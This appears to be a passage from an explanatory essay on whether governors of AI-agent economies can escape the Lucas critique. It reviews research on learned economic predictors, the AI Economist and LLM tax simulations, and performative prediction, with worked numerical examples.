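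An intervention has a direct effect, which assumes that beliefs about the regime stay fixed, and a further effect if people come to believe that the regime has changed. A model fitted within one regime captures only the direct effect. To judge whether an intervention gives people reason to revise their beliefs, Leeper and Zha divide its direct effect by the standard deviation that such effects normally have over the same period. If the result is well below two, the intervention looks like ordinary variation, and people have no reason to revise their beliefs.

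By this measure, a small intervention that persists is riskier than a large one that soon ends. Take the simple case in which every monthly surprise has the same effect on the outcome. A run of n surprises, each e times the usual size, then gives a statistic of

en / √n = e√n.

On Leeper and Zha's measure of how unusual a series of policy surprises is, sixteen months of surprises at half the usual size give a value of 2. A single surprise three times as large as each of those gives about 0.4 over the same period. In US data, Leeper and Zha found that many of the interventions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest but can still change forecasts enough to matter.

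Economists still rely on this argument. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* uses it to justify one of its two ways of carrying out a policy, in which the central bank surprises the public every quarter by departing from its usual rule. The best path the study calculates for US interest rates over the eight quarters from the start of 2006 requires large surprises for several quarters in a row, which makes it less believable that the public would keep being surprised. The basic calculation does not penalize large interest rate movements, so nothing in it keeps the intervention modest. In the other method, the bank announces its path in advance and the forecast includes how people respond, so the study does not have to assume repeated surprises.

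### Learned models of an economy

Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, tested whether machine-learning models can predict an economy after its rules change. Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models grew out of Lucas's remedy, and economists can solve them again for a new rule. Xu used eight DSGE models as artificial economies and trained five kinds of predictor on data from each, ranging from a linear regression to transformers, the architecture behind language models. The predictors had to forecast the next quarter from the current one and the upcoming random shocks.

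Under the old rule, the predictors' typical error in the main economies was between 0.004 and 0.08 standard deviations. The table gives the range of errors under a new rule, first for predictors trained only on the old rule and then for predictors trained on the same amount of data from many rules.

| Economy | Change of rule | Trained on old rule | Trained on many rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic business cycle | Higher, more persistent public spending | 0.69–2.91 | 0.02–0.30 |
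| Slow-moving prices | Stronger response to inflation | 0.19–0.21 | 0.06–0.14 |
| Two types of household | Stricter control of public debt | 0.25–0.28 | 0.03–0.27 |
| Two countries | Interest rates respond to the exchange rate | 0.16–0.27 | 0.07–0.24 |
| Job search | Higher unemployment benefit | 3.3–5.7 | 0.02–0.36 |
| Climate | New carbon tax | 4.6–6.9 | 0.09–0.31 |
| Firm entry | Lower cost of starting a firm | 12.9–18.9 | 0.03–0.72 |
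| European Central Bank model | Stronger response to inflation | 0.09–0.19 | 0.03–0.42 |

The errors are large when the new rule moves the economy to a state it had never reached before. Cheaper entry, for example, raises the number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4. A stronger response to inflation keeps the economy closer to its usual state, and the errors stay small, which is consistent with what Rudebusch found.

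These figures measure more than the effect described by the Lucas critique. When Xu kept the old rule in the basic economy but made the shocks five times their usual size, the three most flexible predictors had errors of 3.3 to 3.8, larger than their errors under the new rule. Much of the failure may therefore be ordinary extrapolation error, which would occur even if nobody had changed their behavior. The benchmark results also cover forecasts only one quarter ahead, and errors could build up over longer periods.

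Xu cautions that a predictor could keep some of the relations it has learned and insert the new rule, but generally not those for variables that depend on expectations. Next quarter's capital stock, for example, is what remains of the current stock plus investment, whatever the rule is. But investment, consumption and prices depend on what people expect the rule to be in future, so their relations generally change when the rule does. Xu argues that the only way to recover them is to solve the economic model again, and that more data from the old regime would not help.

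Training on many rules greatly reduced the largest errors, but the test rules lay within the range of the training data. In the European Central Bank model, where errors were already small, this training made the three most flexible predictors worse. Xu also did not compare this data with equally varied data from another source, so the gain may come from the variety of the data and not from economic theory. If so, a governor that can test copies of AI agents would not need a theory of their behaviour.

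### A household that has to learn

The people in these simulated economies understand a new rule immediately. *Can an AI Agent Hit a Moving Target?* (Shi, 2025) replaces them with a single household, trained by reinforcement learning, that decides each day how much to save and how much money to hold. Holding money makes purchases cheaper, but the money loses value when prices rise. The money supply stays constant for about 27 simulated years, then begins without warning to grow by 1 per cent a day, which multiplies it nearly 38 times in a year.

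Shi examined the household's strategy after about 60 years of this. A household with rational expectations, which understands how its economy works, would have cut its money holdings by around 90 per cent. The learning household made about a quarter of that adjustment, cutting its holdings by 22 per cent if it experimented little and by 25 per cent if it experimented more. Shi does not report how long this took, so the result is better evidence of the size of the adjustment than of its speed.

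The household had little to gain from adapting, since consumption differs by only 0.3 per cent between the two regimes even with full adjustment. Shi chose such an extreme rate of money growth because the household struggled to notice a change when both regimes gave similar rewards. The people in Leeper and Zha's economy overlook a small change because it resembles ordinary variation, whereas Shi's household overlooks a change because it barely affects its rewards.

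At one decision a day, 60 years is about 22,000 decisions. A large population of software agents could make that many in an afternoon, so the figure should not be read as a forecast for AI agents. The household also learned alone, using a 2015 method that adjusts its strategy in small steps. Shi notes that newer methods may let agents learn from one another's experience.

### When could a governor of AI agents ignore the critique?

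A governor could reasonably keep using old estimates if the rule change is small, the agents learn slowly, and the new rule is hard to get around.

The governor controls the size of the change, so this is the easiest condition to meet. But Leeper and Zha judge size against past variation, and a platform that has always charged the same fee has no past variation to use. A small change can also cross a threshold, such as the fee at which agents start packing several units of work into one call.

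Most AI agents would probably not be slow to learn of a rule change. People in Leeper and Zha's economy have to infer the regime from noisy data, while an agent can often read the fee. Keeping the fee secret would not delay agents much either. In the simple case above, a lasting change of a tenth of the usual variation reaches a value of 2 after 400 observations, which take 33 years if made monthly and 17 days if made hourly. Agents are an exception if their weights are fixed and they cannot see the fee.

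The most doubtful condition is that there is no easy way to avoid the rule. Monetary policy provides little evidence about this, because households have few ways to avoid the central bank's interest rate. A platform's fee is more like the taxes on soft drinks and executive pay, which people found ways to reduce, and AI agents can easily search for such ways.

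## Does training the policy and the agents together escape the critique?

A governor who expects agents to get around a new rule can use two-level reinforcement learning, in which simulated agents learn how to act under a rule while a planner learns which rule to set from how they respond. The planner judges each rule by what agents do once they have started to adapt, so it does not need a forecast based on old behaviour. Several research groups have claimed that this avoids or at least weakens the Lucas critique. The claim holds for the simulated agents, but not for agents that differ from them or for options the simulation left out.

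Zheng, Trott and colleagues developed the best-known system of this kind at the software company Salesforce and described it in *The AI Economist* (2020). The journal version (2022) tested it in more economies and against a stronger alternative. The system is small and old by current standards, but later work on the problem still starts from it.

### An economy of wood, stone and houses

The agents live in a grid world called Gather-Trade-Build. They collect wood and stone, which grow back at random, and can sell them to one another for up to 10 coins a unit. An agent that uses one unit of each to build a house earns between 10 and 30 coins, depending on its skill. Moving, gathering, trading and building all take labour. The smaller version has four agents on a 25-by-25 grid, and the larger has ten on a 40-by-40 grid.

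Each agent tries to maximise its utility,

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L,

where C is the number of coins it holds, L is all the labour it has done so far, and η controls how quickly extra coins lose their value. If η were 0.5, for example, one more coin would be worth 0.1 to an agent with 100 coins and 0.05 to an agent with 400. The agent's reward at each step is the change in its utility. Nobody told the agents to specialise, but those with little building skill learned to gather and sell materials, and the most skilled agent learned to buy materials and build.

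A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year the planner sets a marginal tax rate, the share taken from the next coin earned, for each of seven income brackets. Each rate can be any multiple of 5 per cent from 0 to 100, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. At the end of the year all the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares. The planner can see incomes, holdings and market prices, but not how skilled each agent is.

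Zheng and colleagues gave the planner one of two objectives. The first multiplies productivity, the total number of coins, by equality, which they define for N agents as

1 − [N / (N − 1)] × Gini.

The Gini index is a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if all agents hold the same amount and 0 if one agent holds everything. Suppose three agents have 100 coins each and a fourth has 500. The total is 800 and equality is 0.5, so the score is 400. If a tax left the first three with 125 coins each and the fourth with 325, the total would fall to 700, but equality would rise to about 0.71 and the score to 500. The second objective, called utilitarian, adds up the agents' utilities and gives more weight to agents with lower incomes.

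### Random taxes first, then a planner that learns

If the planner and the agents start learning at the same time, the planner gets misleading information. Untrained agents do a lot of work for little income, and a high tax takes most of that income. They may learn to do nothing, and the planner may then learn from agents that would have worked if they had practised more.

Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by training in stages. The agents first spent 50 million steps in an economy without taxes, while the researchers gradually raised the penalty for working. The researchers then introduced taxes, with a cap on the rates that rose over time. In the 2020 version, the cap rose from 10 to 100 per cent over the first 54 million samples. At this point, a term in the planner's objective rewarded randomness, so it tried tax schedules of every kind before it began trying to set good ones. The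 agents could see the current rates and learned how to respond to them.

The researchers then reduced the reward for randomness, and from about 30 million steps the planner began to choose rates that raised welfare. The agents kept learning alongside it until the taxed phase had run for a billion steps. When the researchers withdrew the randomness too quickly, the planner failed to improve.

The random stage is the part that answers Lucas's critique. Records from a single tax schedule can only be used to estimate g, but agents trained under many schedules, with the tax rates among their inputs, approximate f, which includes the effect of the rule. In most cases, Xu's predictors of artificial economies also made much smaller errors after training on many rules.

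### The Saez formula, and an elasticity of three

The main rival was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal tax rate at income z as

τ(z) = [1 − G(z)] / [1 − G(z) + a(z) × e(z)].

G(z) is the weight the governor puts on an extra coin for people who earn more than z, relative to an extra coin for the average person. a(z) is large if many people earn about z and few earn more. e(z) is the elasticity of income with respect to the share people keep after tax. A higher rate at z raises money from everyone above z but discourages people near z from earning more, and the formula balances the two effects. For example, if G is 0.4 and a is 1.5, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 31 per cent, while an elasticity of 3 gives 12 per cent.

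Zheng and colleagues first compared the two methods in an economy simple enough for the formula to be correct. A hundred agents each chose once how many hours to work, and no agent's choice affected another's. The planner arrived at nearly the same tax schedule as the formula, and the small difference in welfare was not statistically significant. The result shows that two-level training can find a known answer without being given the theory behind it.

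In Gather-Trade-Build with four agents, the learned taxes beat the Saez taxes by more than 8 per cent on the utilitarian objective and by more than 12 per cent on equality times productivity. With ten agents the gains were smaller, at a little over 2 per cent and 8.6 per cent. The highest rates in the learned schedule for four agents fall on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and the lowest fall on the brackets on either side. The researchers could not give an intuitive explanation for such schedules, although repeated training runs in the same economy produced similar ones.

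The most informative result is that welfare was highest when the researchers used an elasticity of about 3 in the Saez formula, although their estimate of the elasticity was about 0.87. They made the estimate by training agents under a range of flat taxes and regressing total income on the share of income the agents kept. They found the higher value by trying many values in the formula, retraining the agents each time.

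Real tax authorities never have data this good. The researchers set the tax rates themselves, nothing else in the economy changed, and they could produce as many observations as they liked. The estimate was still less than a third of the value that gave the best taxes.

Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to agents' effects on one another. The Saez formula assumes that a tax on high incomes changes only the behaviour of people with high incomes. In the simulation, when the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins went up, the two least skilled agents earned less, though their incomes never reached that bracket. The most skilled agent built less and bought fewer materials from them, and the price of materials fell.

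Suppose, for example, that a builder makes ten houses, each from one unit of wood and one of stone, and pays gatherers 5 coins per unit. The gatherers earn 100 coins. If a higher tax leads the builder to make only eight houses, and weaker demand lowers the price to 4 coins, they earn 64. A tax they do not pay has cut their income by 36 per cent. A governor who cares most about the poor should count this loss against the tax.

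The regression measured how total income responds to a flat tax, so it already included some of these effects. But a flat tax changes everyone's rate at once and cannot show what happens to gatherers when only builders face a higher rate. The governor needs that information to set rates by bracket. The value of 3 is also more a correction than an elasticity. It makes the formula's taxes low enough to compensate for what the formula omits, and the researchers could find it only by running the full simulation.

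Tuning the formula in this way also made it a stronger baseline. In the 2020 version by Zheng and colleagues, where the Saez taxes relied on a regression estimate, the planner's advantage in equality times productivity was 16 per cent, compared with 12 per cent against the tuned formula, although the two versions also differ in other ways.

### Avoiding tax by changing when income arrives

The simulated workers also learned to avoid tax by choosing when to earn income, though they could not hide it from the planner. Suppose the tax rate is 40 per cent on the first 100 coins of a year's income and 10 per cent on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in total. If it instead earns 200 coins in one year and nothing in the other, it pays 40 on the first 100 and 10 on the second, for a total of 50, which saves it 30 coins without doing less work.

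If the rates are reversed, with 10 per cent on the first 100 coins and 40 per cent above, the tax over the two years is 20 coins on steady earnings and 50 on bunched earnings, so there is no longer a reason to bunch income. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues found that high earners among their agents alternated between good and bad years under the Saez taxes and the learned taxes, both of which have lower rates on some higher incomes. They did not under a schedule based on US federal income tax, where the rate rises with income.

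US executives did something similar when they exercised their stock options before the 1993 tax rise, although they were responding to one announced change and the simulated agents to a permanent feature of the schedule. The Saez formula covers a single year, so it cannot account for such behaviour. The planner was able to account for it because the avoidance happened during training and reduced its score, but it still kept the schedule that encouraged bunching. Its revenue fell as avoidance increased, but it still collected more than any of the other tax systems.

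Joint training therefore dealt with a form of tax avoidance that the researchers had not written into the simulation. But they had made it possible by letting agents decide how much to work in each tax year.

### A trial with people

Zheng and colleagues also tested one of their tax schedules on people in 2020. They recruited participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, and paid them a bonus that depended on their utility in the game. Participants played in groups of four, with a different tax system in each five-minute round: no tax, the US schedule, the Saez taxes or a learned schedule that the researchers called "Camelback" because of its two humps.

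The game differed from the simulation in several ways. None of the trading interfaces the researchers tried was easy enough to use, so they switched trading off. Moving and gathering cost nothing, and building cost more. People were less productive than the trained agents, so the researchers divided every tax bracket's income limits by three. They did not retrain or adjust the learned tax rates.

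In a first batch of 51 rounds, the learned schedule scored about the same as the Saez taxes on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no tax. In a second batch of 60 rounds, it produced significantly higher welfare than all three alternatives when the researchers gave more weight to poorer players. The researchers excluded from these results 14 rounds in which the group earned fewer than 1,000 coins, because some players had connection problems or did not move. But taxes can also reduce earnings, so this cutoff could hide some of the harm a tax does.

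It is encouraging that a schedule learned from software agents worked at all for people. The trial is weaker evidence about the Lucas critique, because the planner did not adjust to the participants and each tax year lasted only 30 seconds. The researchers also removed trade, which was the main way agents had affected one another in the simulation. They had attributed the Saez formula's shortfall there to these interactions. The result that matters most for the critique is the gap between 0.87 and 3, and the trial did not test it on people.

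Some participants also blocked others from reaching wood and stone, or trapped them in corners. The trained agents could have done the same, but they could profit from trade and had learned not to waste time obstructing others. Zheng and colleagues thought that the participants' lack of trade explained part of the difference, and that people may also share an intuition that fencing off resources is worthwhile.

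### Did the planner need to watch the agents?

The AI Economist's planner takes in data about the economy and can change its tax rates every year. To test whether its success depends on reacting to that data, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legislative Models*, replaced everything the planner could observe with a row of ones. Its performance did not change, and they concluded that rates fixed in advance were good enough in this economy.

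If they are right, the benefit of joint training came from searching for a good schedule, not from adjusting it afterwards. That makes the method close to Lucas's remedy, except that the agents' responses come from trial and error instead of equations. It also means that the experiments provide little evidence about a harder problem, in which agents keep changing after the rule takes effect and the governor has to keep up with them. Gasztowtt and colleagues ran this test only three times, and note that real economies may need rates that respond to conditions.

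They then compared several kinds of planner in three simple games. In one, Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back only if enough other apples remain nearby. Left alone, the agents pick too many. The planner sets a tax that depends on how many apples an agent has picked recently. For each new tax, the researchers let the agents adapt over several rounds before scoring the result.

In Harvest, the AI Economist did no better than a simple method that usually repeats the best tax found so far and occasionally tries another at random. Language models did about as well as both and needed far fewer attempts. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, settled on a tax after about 36 scored rounds, compared with 984 for the AI Economist. GPT-4o mini needed three rounds to score each tax reliably, so it had tried only about a dozen.

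This difference matters to a governor who wants to learn from a real population, because each attempt means imposing a rule and waiting for agents to adapt to it. That might be acceptable a dozen times but hardly a thousand. The language models did worse than the AI Economist in a second game, where agents had to clean a polluted river before apples would grow, and cleaning put whoever did it at a disadvantage. The best solution was a large reward for cleaning, but the language models often did not set such an extreme incentive. Their final scores were 35.6 and 39.2, against 43.9 for the AI Economist.

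### Language models as workers and planners

*LLM Economist* replaces both levels of the AI Economist with language models. Its 100 workers run on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by 2026 standards. Each worker is given a skill level drawn from US census data and a short biography, such as that of a teacher who supports public services or an entrepreneur who dislikes taxes, and chooses how many hours to work. Another copy of the model acts as planner and can raise or lower each tax rate by up to 20 percentage points at the start of a tax year.

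The models' weights stay fixed throughout. The workers and the planner learn only from their prompts, which contain a record of what they tried and how well it worked. Some of the adaptation comes from the researchers, who can write advice into the prompts. For example, if a worker cuts its hours and its utility falls, the prompt can include advice that it is working too little and should work more.

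The researchers varied the length of the tax year to find out how long workers need before the planner can learn anything from them. The table gives their results and the approximate number of tax years, calculated from the total number of steps.

| Steps in a tax year | Total steps | Tax years | Share of optimal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 39 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 38 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 31 | 84.9% |
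| 128 | 6,000 | 47 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 23 | 90.0% |

The planner had about 39 opportunities to change the rates with the shortest year and 47 with a year of 128 steps, so the number of attempts does not explain much of the difference. With a longer year, the workers had adapted further by the time the planner judged the result. After a tax change, their utility kept improving for around 120 steps. A planner that judged the result after eight steps therefore based its next decision on workers who had barely begun to respond.

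Any governor who evaluates a rule too early faces this problem. The early response can also be too large, as it was among US executives in 1993.

The other results depend a good deal on the set-up. When the researchers removed the sentence that told the planner to stay with successful tax rates, its score fell from 84.9 to 63.0 per cent of optimal welfare. The score was 98.2 per cent when they ran the simulation on GPT-4o, compared with 90.0 per cent on Llama. The improvement could come from a better planner or from workers who respond more consistently, and the comparison does not separate the two.

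Both of the detailed tax comparisons in *LLM Economist* favour a tuned Saez schedule over the planner, although the abstract states that the planner improves welfare relative to Saez taxes. In the version with seven brackets, the tuned Saez taxes raised welfare by 114 per cent over the US schedule, and the planner raised it by 93 per cent. The researchers found the Saez taxes by searching near the planner's own solution, so the Saez result is partly due to the planner. Better taxes that neither method found could also exist further from that solution.

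### Does voting help?

In one version of the simulation, the workers vote at the end of each year on whether to keep or replace the planner. Candidates write short platforms to win votes. *LLM Economist* presents this as a way to stabilise long-run outcomes and mitigate the Lucas critique, because the rules can then evolve with the economy.

The experiments do not support this very well. In a society of three workers, two repeatedly elected each other, and the third ended up with about 25 per cent less utility. With 100 workers, a new planner took over almost every year. Welfare jumped when a good tax schedule came in and drifted when a poor one did. The researchers suggest that this turnover can sometimes lead to better taxes than a fixed schedule would, which may be true, but that is a different benefit from stability.

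The reasoning is also flawed, because changing the rule more often does not make behaviour under the next rule easier to predict. It could make prediction harder, since Lucas thought that responses to erratic policy were unpredictable. Elections might still be valuable because they let agents remove a bad rule after experiencing it, which would reduce the harm from a wrong forecast.

### Two simulations that disagree about having no taxes

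*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system with a more detailed economy. A language model acts as the government and sets taxes for 50 households, which are also language models. The households decide how much to work and consume, and every three months they review their past decisions. Prices and wages rise and fall with supply and demand. In a simulation of 120 months, the government's taxes scored about the same as the Saez and US taxes on equality times productivity for the first 40 months, and higher after that. Inflation was about 8 per cent under the government's taxes and lowest under the Saez taxes.

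The two simulations give opposite results for productivity in an economy without taxes. In Gather-Trade-Build, the untaxed economy always had the highest productivity and the lowest equality, as standard economic theory would suggest. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, it had the lowest productivity, and unemployment rose above 10 per cent. Both teams measure productivity by how much money or wealth the agents accumulate, so different definitions are unlikely to explain the reversal.

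Either result could be right for some real economy. But a planner would learn that taxes reduce production in one of these simulations and increase it in the other, even though the agents adapt in both. Which way adaptive agents respond depends partly on how the researchers designed them and the economy around them.

### What joint training leaves out

Zheng and colleagues write that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because by design it considers agents that adapt along with the rule. In symbols, a planner in two-level training chooses the rule λ that maximises its measure of success,

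W(λ, f(s; λ, φ̂)),

where φ̂ stands for the features of the simulated agents and their world. Behaviour varies with the rule here, as it should. But what the governor gets in practice is W(λ, f(s; λ, φ)), where φ describes the real population. Longer training does nothing to close the gap between φ̂ and φ.

If φ stayed the same under every rule, this gap would be an ordinary modelling error that a governor could reduce by collecting better data. But operators may respond to a rule by choosing different agents, in which case φ depends on the rule and the Lucas critique applies again.

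The gap can come from actions that the simulation does not include. Agents in Gather-Trade-Build have 50 possible actions, but they cannot leave the economy, and new agents cannot enter it. Workers in *LLM Economist* can only change their hours. In the platform example with a fee per call, a planner trained with agents that could not pack work into fewer calls would settle on a fee of 5 and expect a load of 500. The real load would be 750, the same as for the platform that extrapolated from its records.

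This problem is more serious with AI agents because an operator can run the same agent under two accounts. The schedule that removed the benefit of bunching income, with 10 per cent on the first 100 coins and 40 per cent above, encourages operators to split income this way. One account that earns 200 coins in a year pays 50. Two accounts that earn 100 each pay 20 in total, and the second account also collects its own share of the redistributed revenue. None of these simulations lets agents split their income between accounts, so a planner trained in them would not learn to avoid schedules that encourage it.

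A population may also learn differently from the agents in training. All the workers in Gather-Trade-Build used the same learning method and shared a single neural network, so what one discovered was available to the rest. The planner was therefore trained on only that method's responses to taxes. A weaker learner would miss some opportunities, as Shi's simulated household did when it made only a quarter of the rational adjustment to inflation. A stronger one might find opportunities that the trained agents overlooked. Rawat lists the need for an accurate simulator among the limits on what reinforcement learning has achieved.

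Errors in the simulation do more harm when the planner searches through many rules. Suppose 1,000 tax schedules are equally good in reality, and the simulation misjudges each of them by a random amount. The schedule that looks best will on average appear better than it is by about 3.2 standard deviations of that error. A planner therefore selects rules partly because they are good and partly because the simulation overrates them. With 1.8 billion schedules to choose from, this overrating could matter a great deal, although the effect is limited because similar schedules tend to share the same errors.

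Zheng and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They say that their simulation has few agents, lacks grounding in real-world data and omits many of the choices people face, and that nobody should apply its conclusions to real taxes. They also defend modelling only rational agents, arguing that rational behaviour is an important benchmark and a reasonable assumption for taxes because the stakes are high and people face the same decision repeatedly.

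This defence is plausible for taxpayers, and perhaps more so for software agents that can run a decision thousands of times. But it concerns how well agents choose among their options, and gives no reason to think the simulation contains them all. High stakes and repetition may even make missing options a bigger problem, since agents then have the most to gain from inventing a new way to avoid the tax.

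*ADAGE* generalises the AI Economist to other problems and makes a weaker claim, that letting agents condition their behaviour on the rule "helps mitigate the Lucas critique". In one experiment, a simulated trader balances profit against market share, and its strategy takes the weight on each as an input. After training on many weights, this single strategy behaved much like five others, each trained separately for one weight. The same approach lets an agent respond to a new tax rate without further training. The researchers add that training must cover a wide enough range of values, and they leave open whether learning reaches an equilibrium.

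Even with known agents and a simple rule, the results in *ADAGE* are uneven. In another experiment, a planner taxed traders for switching between entering a market and staying out, to keep the number of traders in the market steadier. With the tax, that number varied less at seven of the nine market sizes tested and more at the other two.

A further experiment in *ADAGE* suggests how a governor might bring φ̂ closer to φ. The researchers used data from a laboratory market with human participants, where prices fluctuated more than they would among fully rational traders. They adjusted the penalty their simulated traders incurred for processing information until the simulated prices resembled the real ones, which reduced the average error from 0.013 to 0.005. This makes the simulated traders more realistic in the market where the data came from. To use them to choose a new rule, a governor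 would also need that penalty to stay the same when the rule changed, and data from a single market cannot show whether it would.

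## Can a governor keep up by re-estimating and resetting the rule?

A governor that cannot predict how agents will respond to a rule can still set one, watch what happens, and reset it. The resets settle on a rule that no longer needs changing if agents respond weakly, but can swing further and further apart if they respond strongly. Even if the resets settle, the final rule may be worse than one the governor never tried. Agents that expect the next rule to depend on their behaviour also have a reason to change that behaviour.

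### Stable rules and best rules

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) develops a theory of this process for machine-learning models whose predictions affect what they predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The same mathematics applies to other rules that a governor fits to data on behaviour. Here θ is the rule, D(θ) is the distribution of behaviour it produces, and ℓ(z; θ) is the governor's loss when the rule is θ and an agent does z. The governor can observe D(θ) only for rules it has tried.

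A *stable rule* is one that the governor would choose again after seeing the behaviour it produces. It minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) with behaviour held fixed at D(θ_stable). The *best rule* minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) when behaviour is D(θ), and so changes with the rule. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) identifies the best rule with the solution of a Stackelberg game, in which the governor anticipates the response. It compares a stable rule to a Nash equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given what the other is doing.

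Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. The coin has a feature x, which is either +1 or −1, and the governor forecasts heads with probability ½ + θx. The true probability is

½ + μx + εθx,

where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the influence of the forecast. The coin could stand for a seller on a platform, with x as a good or bad record and heads as a completed sale. A high rating then makes a sale more likely.

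The forecast is correct on average if θ = μ + εθ, so the stable rule is μ/(1 − ε). If the governor's loss is the squared error, its average is

¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the stable rule is about 0.14 and the best rule is 0.25. Under the stable rule, the platform forecasts a 64 per cent chance of a sale for sellers with good records, and 64 per cent of them make one. Under the best rule it forecasts 75 per cent and only 67.5 per cent do. The average loss is still slightly lower, at 0.225 instead of 0.230, because the exaggerated ratings make sales less random.

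Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call this second way of reducing the loss *steering*, as opposed to learning. In the example, steering also cuts the success rate of sellers with bad records from 40 per cent, when ratings ignore records, to 32.5 per cent. The "best" rule minimises only the loss that the governor chose.

A governor can check whether a rule is stable by refitting it to current data. Refitting can't show whether the rule is the best one, because that depends on behaviour under every other rule, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out. For this reason, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable rules to echo chambers, and a governor could refit one for years without finding evidence against it.

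### When resetting settles down

Let G(θ) be the rule that the governor would choose after seeing the behaviour θ produces. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated resetting converges to a single stable rule if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how sensitive behaviour is to the rule. When the rule moves by one unit, the distribution of behaviour moves by at most ε, where distance is the smallest average change in agents' behaviour that would turn one distribution into the other. β is the most that the slope of the governor's loss can change when either behaviour or the rule moves by one unit. γ is the least that the slope changes when the rule moves by one unit, so it measures how sharply the loss curves.

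The proof follows a single change of rule. Suppose the rule moves by one unit. Behaviour then moves by at most ε, and the slope of the loss at the governor's old choice changes from zero to at most εβ. To bring the slope back to zero, the governor has to move its choice by at most εβ/γ. In general,

|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ (εβ/γ) × |θ − θ′|.

If εβ/γ is below one, G is a *contraction*, meaning it brings any two rules closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that G leaves exactly one rule unchanged. After k resets, the distance to this rule is at most (εβ/γ)^k times the starting distance. If the ratio is one half, ten resets reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

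Perdomo and colleagues also showed that the stable and best rules are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with behaviour. When agents respond weakly to the rule, a governor therefore gives up little by using a stable one.

Suppose a grid operator posts a forecast θ of the evening's net electricity demand, and AI agents that manage home batteries respond to it. Average demand is then 10 + εθ. The operator starts with a forecast of 0 and each day resets it to the last observed average. With a squared-error loss, γ/β is 1, so the resets converge if ε is between −1 and 1.

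If the agents stock up on power when they expect a shortage, ε might be 0.5. The forecasts then go 10, 15, 17.5 and settle at 20. If they sell stored power when they expect high demand, ε might be −1.5, and the forecasts go 10, −5, 17.5, −16.25. A negative number means that homes send more power to the grid than they take from it. A forecast of 4 would be accurate, since it produces demand of 4, but each reset multiplies the forecast's distance from 4 by 1.5. The agents respond in the same way every day, and the growing swings come entirely from how the operator uses the data.

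The operator could instead set the forecast to the average of all demand observed so far. With the same agents and a starting forecast of 0, the next forecasts are 10, 2.5, 3.75 and 3.91, and later ones approach 4. Later resets are smaller because each new day has less weight in the average. This makes the forecast steadier, but also slower to reflect a change in the agents.

### What do the resets converge to?

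*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies what happens when a rule strongly influences behaviour. Hardt assumes that some part of behaviour does not depend on the rule, such as the quality of a video that a platform recommends. This "stable signal", which is the 10 in the grid example, is close to the invariant parameter that Lucas needed.

Hardt adds a penalty δθ² to the squared error, which discourages large values of θ. The next forecast is (10 + εθ)/(1 + δ), and the resets converge if ε is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With ε = −1.5 and δ = 1, the forecasts go 5, 1.25, 4.06 and settle at about 2.9. That forecast is wrong, because it leads to demand of about 5.7.

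The penalty does less harm if the governor only needs a ranking. If the rule has the same influence on every item, the penalty scales all the scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Hardt describes a platform whose own ranking makes up 90 per cent of what drives clicks, and item quality the other 10 per cent. Repeated resetting there would still end with a ranking by quality. But a tax authority needs the right level, so it could not use this result so easily.

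Even the ranking can be wrong if some agents respond more than others. In Hardt's model without a penalty, an item's stable score is its quality divided by one minus the rule's influence on it. If the influence is 0.5 for a seller of quality 5 and zero for a seller of quality 8, their stable scores are 10 and 8, so the worse seller ranks first. On a platform of AI sellers, this would favour the agents best at turning a high rating into further sales.

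Hardt also shows that a governor may not need to wait for the resets to converge. In the grid example, the first three forecasts were 0, 10 and −5. When the forecast rose by 10, demand fell by 15, so ε is −1.5. Demand at a forecast of 0 was 10, so the stable forecast is 10/(1 + 1.5), or 4. This calculation works even though the resets diverge, but it requires the response to be linear and not change over time. A platform that extrapolated from two low fees would miss the point at which agents start packing several units of work into one call.

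### Rules with many parts, and sudden responses

If εβ/γ is slightly above one, a stable rule still exists under mild assumptions, but Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding one is, in the worst case, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. This is true even if the loss is quadratic and behaviour responds linearly to the rule, as in the grid example. The difficulty comes from having many parameters, each with upper and lower limits, as a tax schedule with many brackets would have. Without the limits, a governor facing a linear response could find a stable rule by solving a set of linear equations.

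If agents' behavior changes abruptly at a threshold, there may be no stable rule. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, the likelihood of graduating jumps at that cutoff. In a simpler case, suppose all agents use a service if the posted forecast of congestion is ½ or less, and none do if it is higher. Congestion is then 1 or 0. A governor that posts the last observed value will alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and every other forecast is wrong too.

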